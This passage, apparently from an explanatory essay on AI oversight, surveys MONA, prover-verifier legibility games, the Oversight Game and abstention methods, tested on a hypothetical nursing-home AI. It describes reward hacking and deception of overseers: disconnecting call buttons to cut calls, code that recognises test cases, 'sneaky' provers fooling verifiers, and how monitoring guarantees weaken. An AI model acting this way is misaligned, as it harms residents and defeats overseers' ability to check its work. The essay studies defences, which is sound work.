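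Developers would probably have to train a model to imitate the overseer's approval, because she cannot rate every training step herself. Heath (2026) tried this on the camera task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (original data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (original data) | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best new run) | 0% | 11.9% |

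The last row is weak evidence about safety, since an agent that rarely finishes the task has few chances to cheat. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the poor result to too little training.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, an agent could still write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Disconnecting the call buttons is also a single step, and it reduces calls immediately, so MONA would reward it unless the approval for that step was low enough to outweigh the gain. The AI still has an incentive, too, to make each step look better to the overseer than it is.

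### The price of answers that people can check

Designers can also reward an AI for giving answers that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to predict which were correct. The prover was rewarded in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. Over several rounds, the verifier trained on both kinds of solution and became harder to fool.

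The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only for correctness, its solutions became long and hard to follow, and people judged them less accurately. People judged the helpful prover's solutions after the game about as accurately as those it wrote before any of this training, although it now solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

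Much of that loss may be avoidable. Kim and Lee first train a solver for correctness alone, then train a separate translator to rewrite its solutions so the verifier can check them. The solver got 57.0% of problems right, and 56.9% were right after translation. Their own version of the original game reached only 22.3%, perhaps partly because the prover had no room to reason before writing its solution. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

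A translated solution has to reach the solver's answer but does not have to show how the solver found it. That is enough in mathematics, where a proof is valid however it was found. But an explanation of the year of changes could be entirely correct and still leave out the call system, as could a debate about the year's savings. Both groups also trained their verifiers on problems with known answers, which the manager does not have.

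### Choosing between acting and asking

*The Oversight Game* leaves the AI's existing behaviour unchanged and adds a layer that learns when to consult a person. At each step, the existing AI proposes an action. The layer chooses to "play" or "ask", and at the same time the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
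| **AI asks** | The action goes ahead | The person can allow it, replace it or shut the AI down |

If the AI plays instead of asking, the person cannot stop it. The game is meant for settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible, so safety depends on the AI choosing to ask.

The off-switch game is close to a one-step version of this setup, with shared payoffs and no penalty for asking. In that game, though, the AI could also switch itself off, and the human moved second. The AI also deferred because it was unsure what people wanted, whereas here it learns to ask from rewards and penalties.

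The main theorem gives conditions under which more autonomy for the AI does not harm the person. One is that the game has a potential, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes behaviour. The person's value then has two parts:

person's value = potential + a remainder that depends only on the AI's behaviour

The other condition, called the ask-burden assumption, is that this remainder does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing. Suppose the switch raises the AI's value by 3. The potential also rises by 3, so if the condition holds, the person gains at least 3. But if she had been learning something worth 5 to her from the AI's questions, the remainder falls by 5 and she loses 2 overall.

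Designers can satisfy both conditions by giving the AI and the person the same reward, consisting of a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The guarantee is then trivial, since neither player can raise their own score by lowering the other's. The hard part is specifying which actions are unsafe in each situation. If the designers don't count disconnecting the call buttons as unsafe, both players score best when the AI plays and the person trusts it.

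Another version of the theorem covers rewards that match only approximately. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, and the AI benefits from switching to playing, the switch can lower the person's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 40. The penalty for an unsafe action in the paper's grid experiment was 50, so even small differences in reward can make the guarantee weak.

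That experiment used a map with lava, like Alice's. The existing AI's route crossed lava in three places, and the person could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and each player intervened about 28% of the time. However, the two players trained on the map that contained the lava, with a penalty whenever an unsafe move went ahead, so they learned to ask about a danger they had already met.

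A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant carries out vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without knowing which guests or for how long. In 30 scenarios kept out of training, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and only 3.9% of the safe ones. This shows that an AI can apply what it learned about when to ask to new scenarios from the same collection, but the researchers had marked the risky steps in advance, and language models played both the AI and the person.

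### Whether a faulty model knows when to hold back

Most of these rules need a signal that a case is unfamiliar or uncheckable, and a faulty value model may not produce one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that can abstain from acting, and measures unfamiliarity as the distance between an input and a familiar reference point. By that measure, each contract in the year of changes could count as familiar. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces rewards where both the models and people are uncertain, so it does not reduce the reward for an error that everyone makes confidently.

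The rules therefore fail in different ways on the nursing home's two plans.

| Rule | Disconnecting the buttons in a heat wave | The year of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the worst case | Works if some candidate value model gives working buttons their own weight | Also requires the AI to forecast that the call system will break |
| MONA | Works only if the approval for this one step is low enough | Removes the reward for combining the changes |
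| Accept only checkable answers | The plan is easy to explain, so the checker has to recognise the harm | Works unless a misleading explanation convinces the checker |
| Learn when to ask | Works only if training penalised something similar | Probably fails, because each change looks safe |

Of the four, MONA depends least on recognising the dangerous plan, because it removes the plan's benefit instead of trying to detect the plan. This makes it the most promising for the year of changes, but it offers little against the heat-wave plan.

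For the heat-wave plan, a fixed rule outside the value model may work better. The home could require a nurse's approval for any command that turns off call buttons, however good the AI thinks its reason is. Applying this rule doesn't require judging whether the night is unusual. A mentor could give that approval, as in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), where the agent learns only from a mentor's answers and aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. But a rule about call buttons would not cover the lift company's contract, and a rule that covered every contract would overload the manager again.

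### What people give up by refusing

A perfectly enforced ban on plans that people cannot understand would also block good ones. In 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer could have foreseen its value. In Go, people could safely accept moves they did not understand, because the program was rewarded for winning, which was exactly what its designers wanted. When the reward may be wrong, a plan that people do not understand could score highly because it is brilliant or because it exploits an error in the reward.

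How much an AI gives up by refusing a plan that people can't judge depends on the best plan they can judge. Suppose the best plan they can judge is worth 6, and the plan they can't judge is worth 10 if it is good and −50 if it is harmful.

| Chance that the illegible plan is harmful | Its average value | Gain from refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.4 | −3.4 |
| 6.7% | 6 | 0 |
| 10% | 4 | 2 |
| 30% | −8 | 14 |

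The break-even point depends on the stakes. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 50, refusing would be better above a risk of about 0.4%. If staff could undo most of the damage, reducing the harm to 5, they could accept a risk of up to about 27%. If the good outcome were worth 100, as a new treatment might be, refusing would be better only above a risk of about 63%.

People seldom know how large this risk is for a plan they cannot trace, and it is probably higher than the failure rate among plans they have judged. This is a reason to refuse such plans when their effects would be severe and irreversible, and to allow more of them when mistakes are easy to correct. The manager would still need to know which kind of plan she had been given, and harm that builds up over a year can seem reversible until it can no longer be undone.

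An AI loses less by refusing to act if it uses the delay to ask questions or find an explanation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key, since an AI that is only cautious also avoids good surprises. One answer about an unfamiliar kind of ground can cover every later crossing, so the robot has to take the detour only once, but a plan that people can't understand may need a new explanation every time.

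Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems could do only limited harm. They expect the case for it to grow as AIs learn strategies that people cannot follow. The value lost by refusing such strategies may grow too. If the best plan that people can judge stays at a value of 6 while the best plan they cannot judge rises from 10 to 100, each refusal of a good plan loses 94 instead of 4. A nursing home that keeps refusing such plans may lose residents to one that accepts them.
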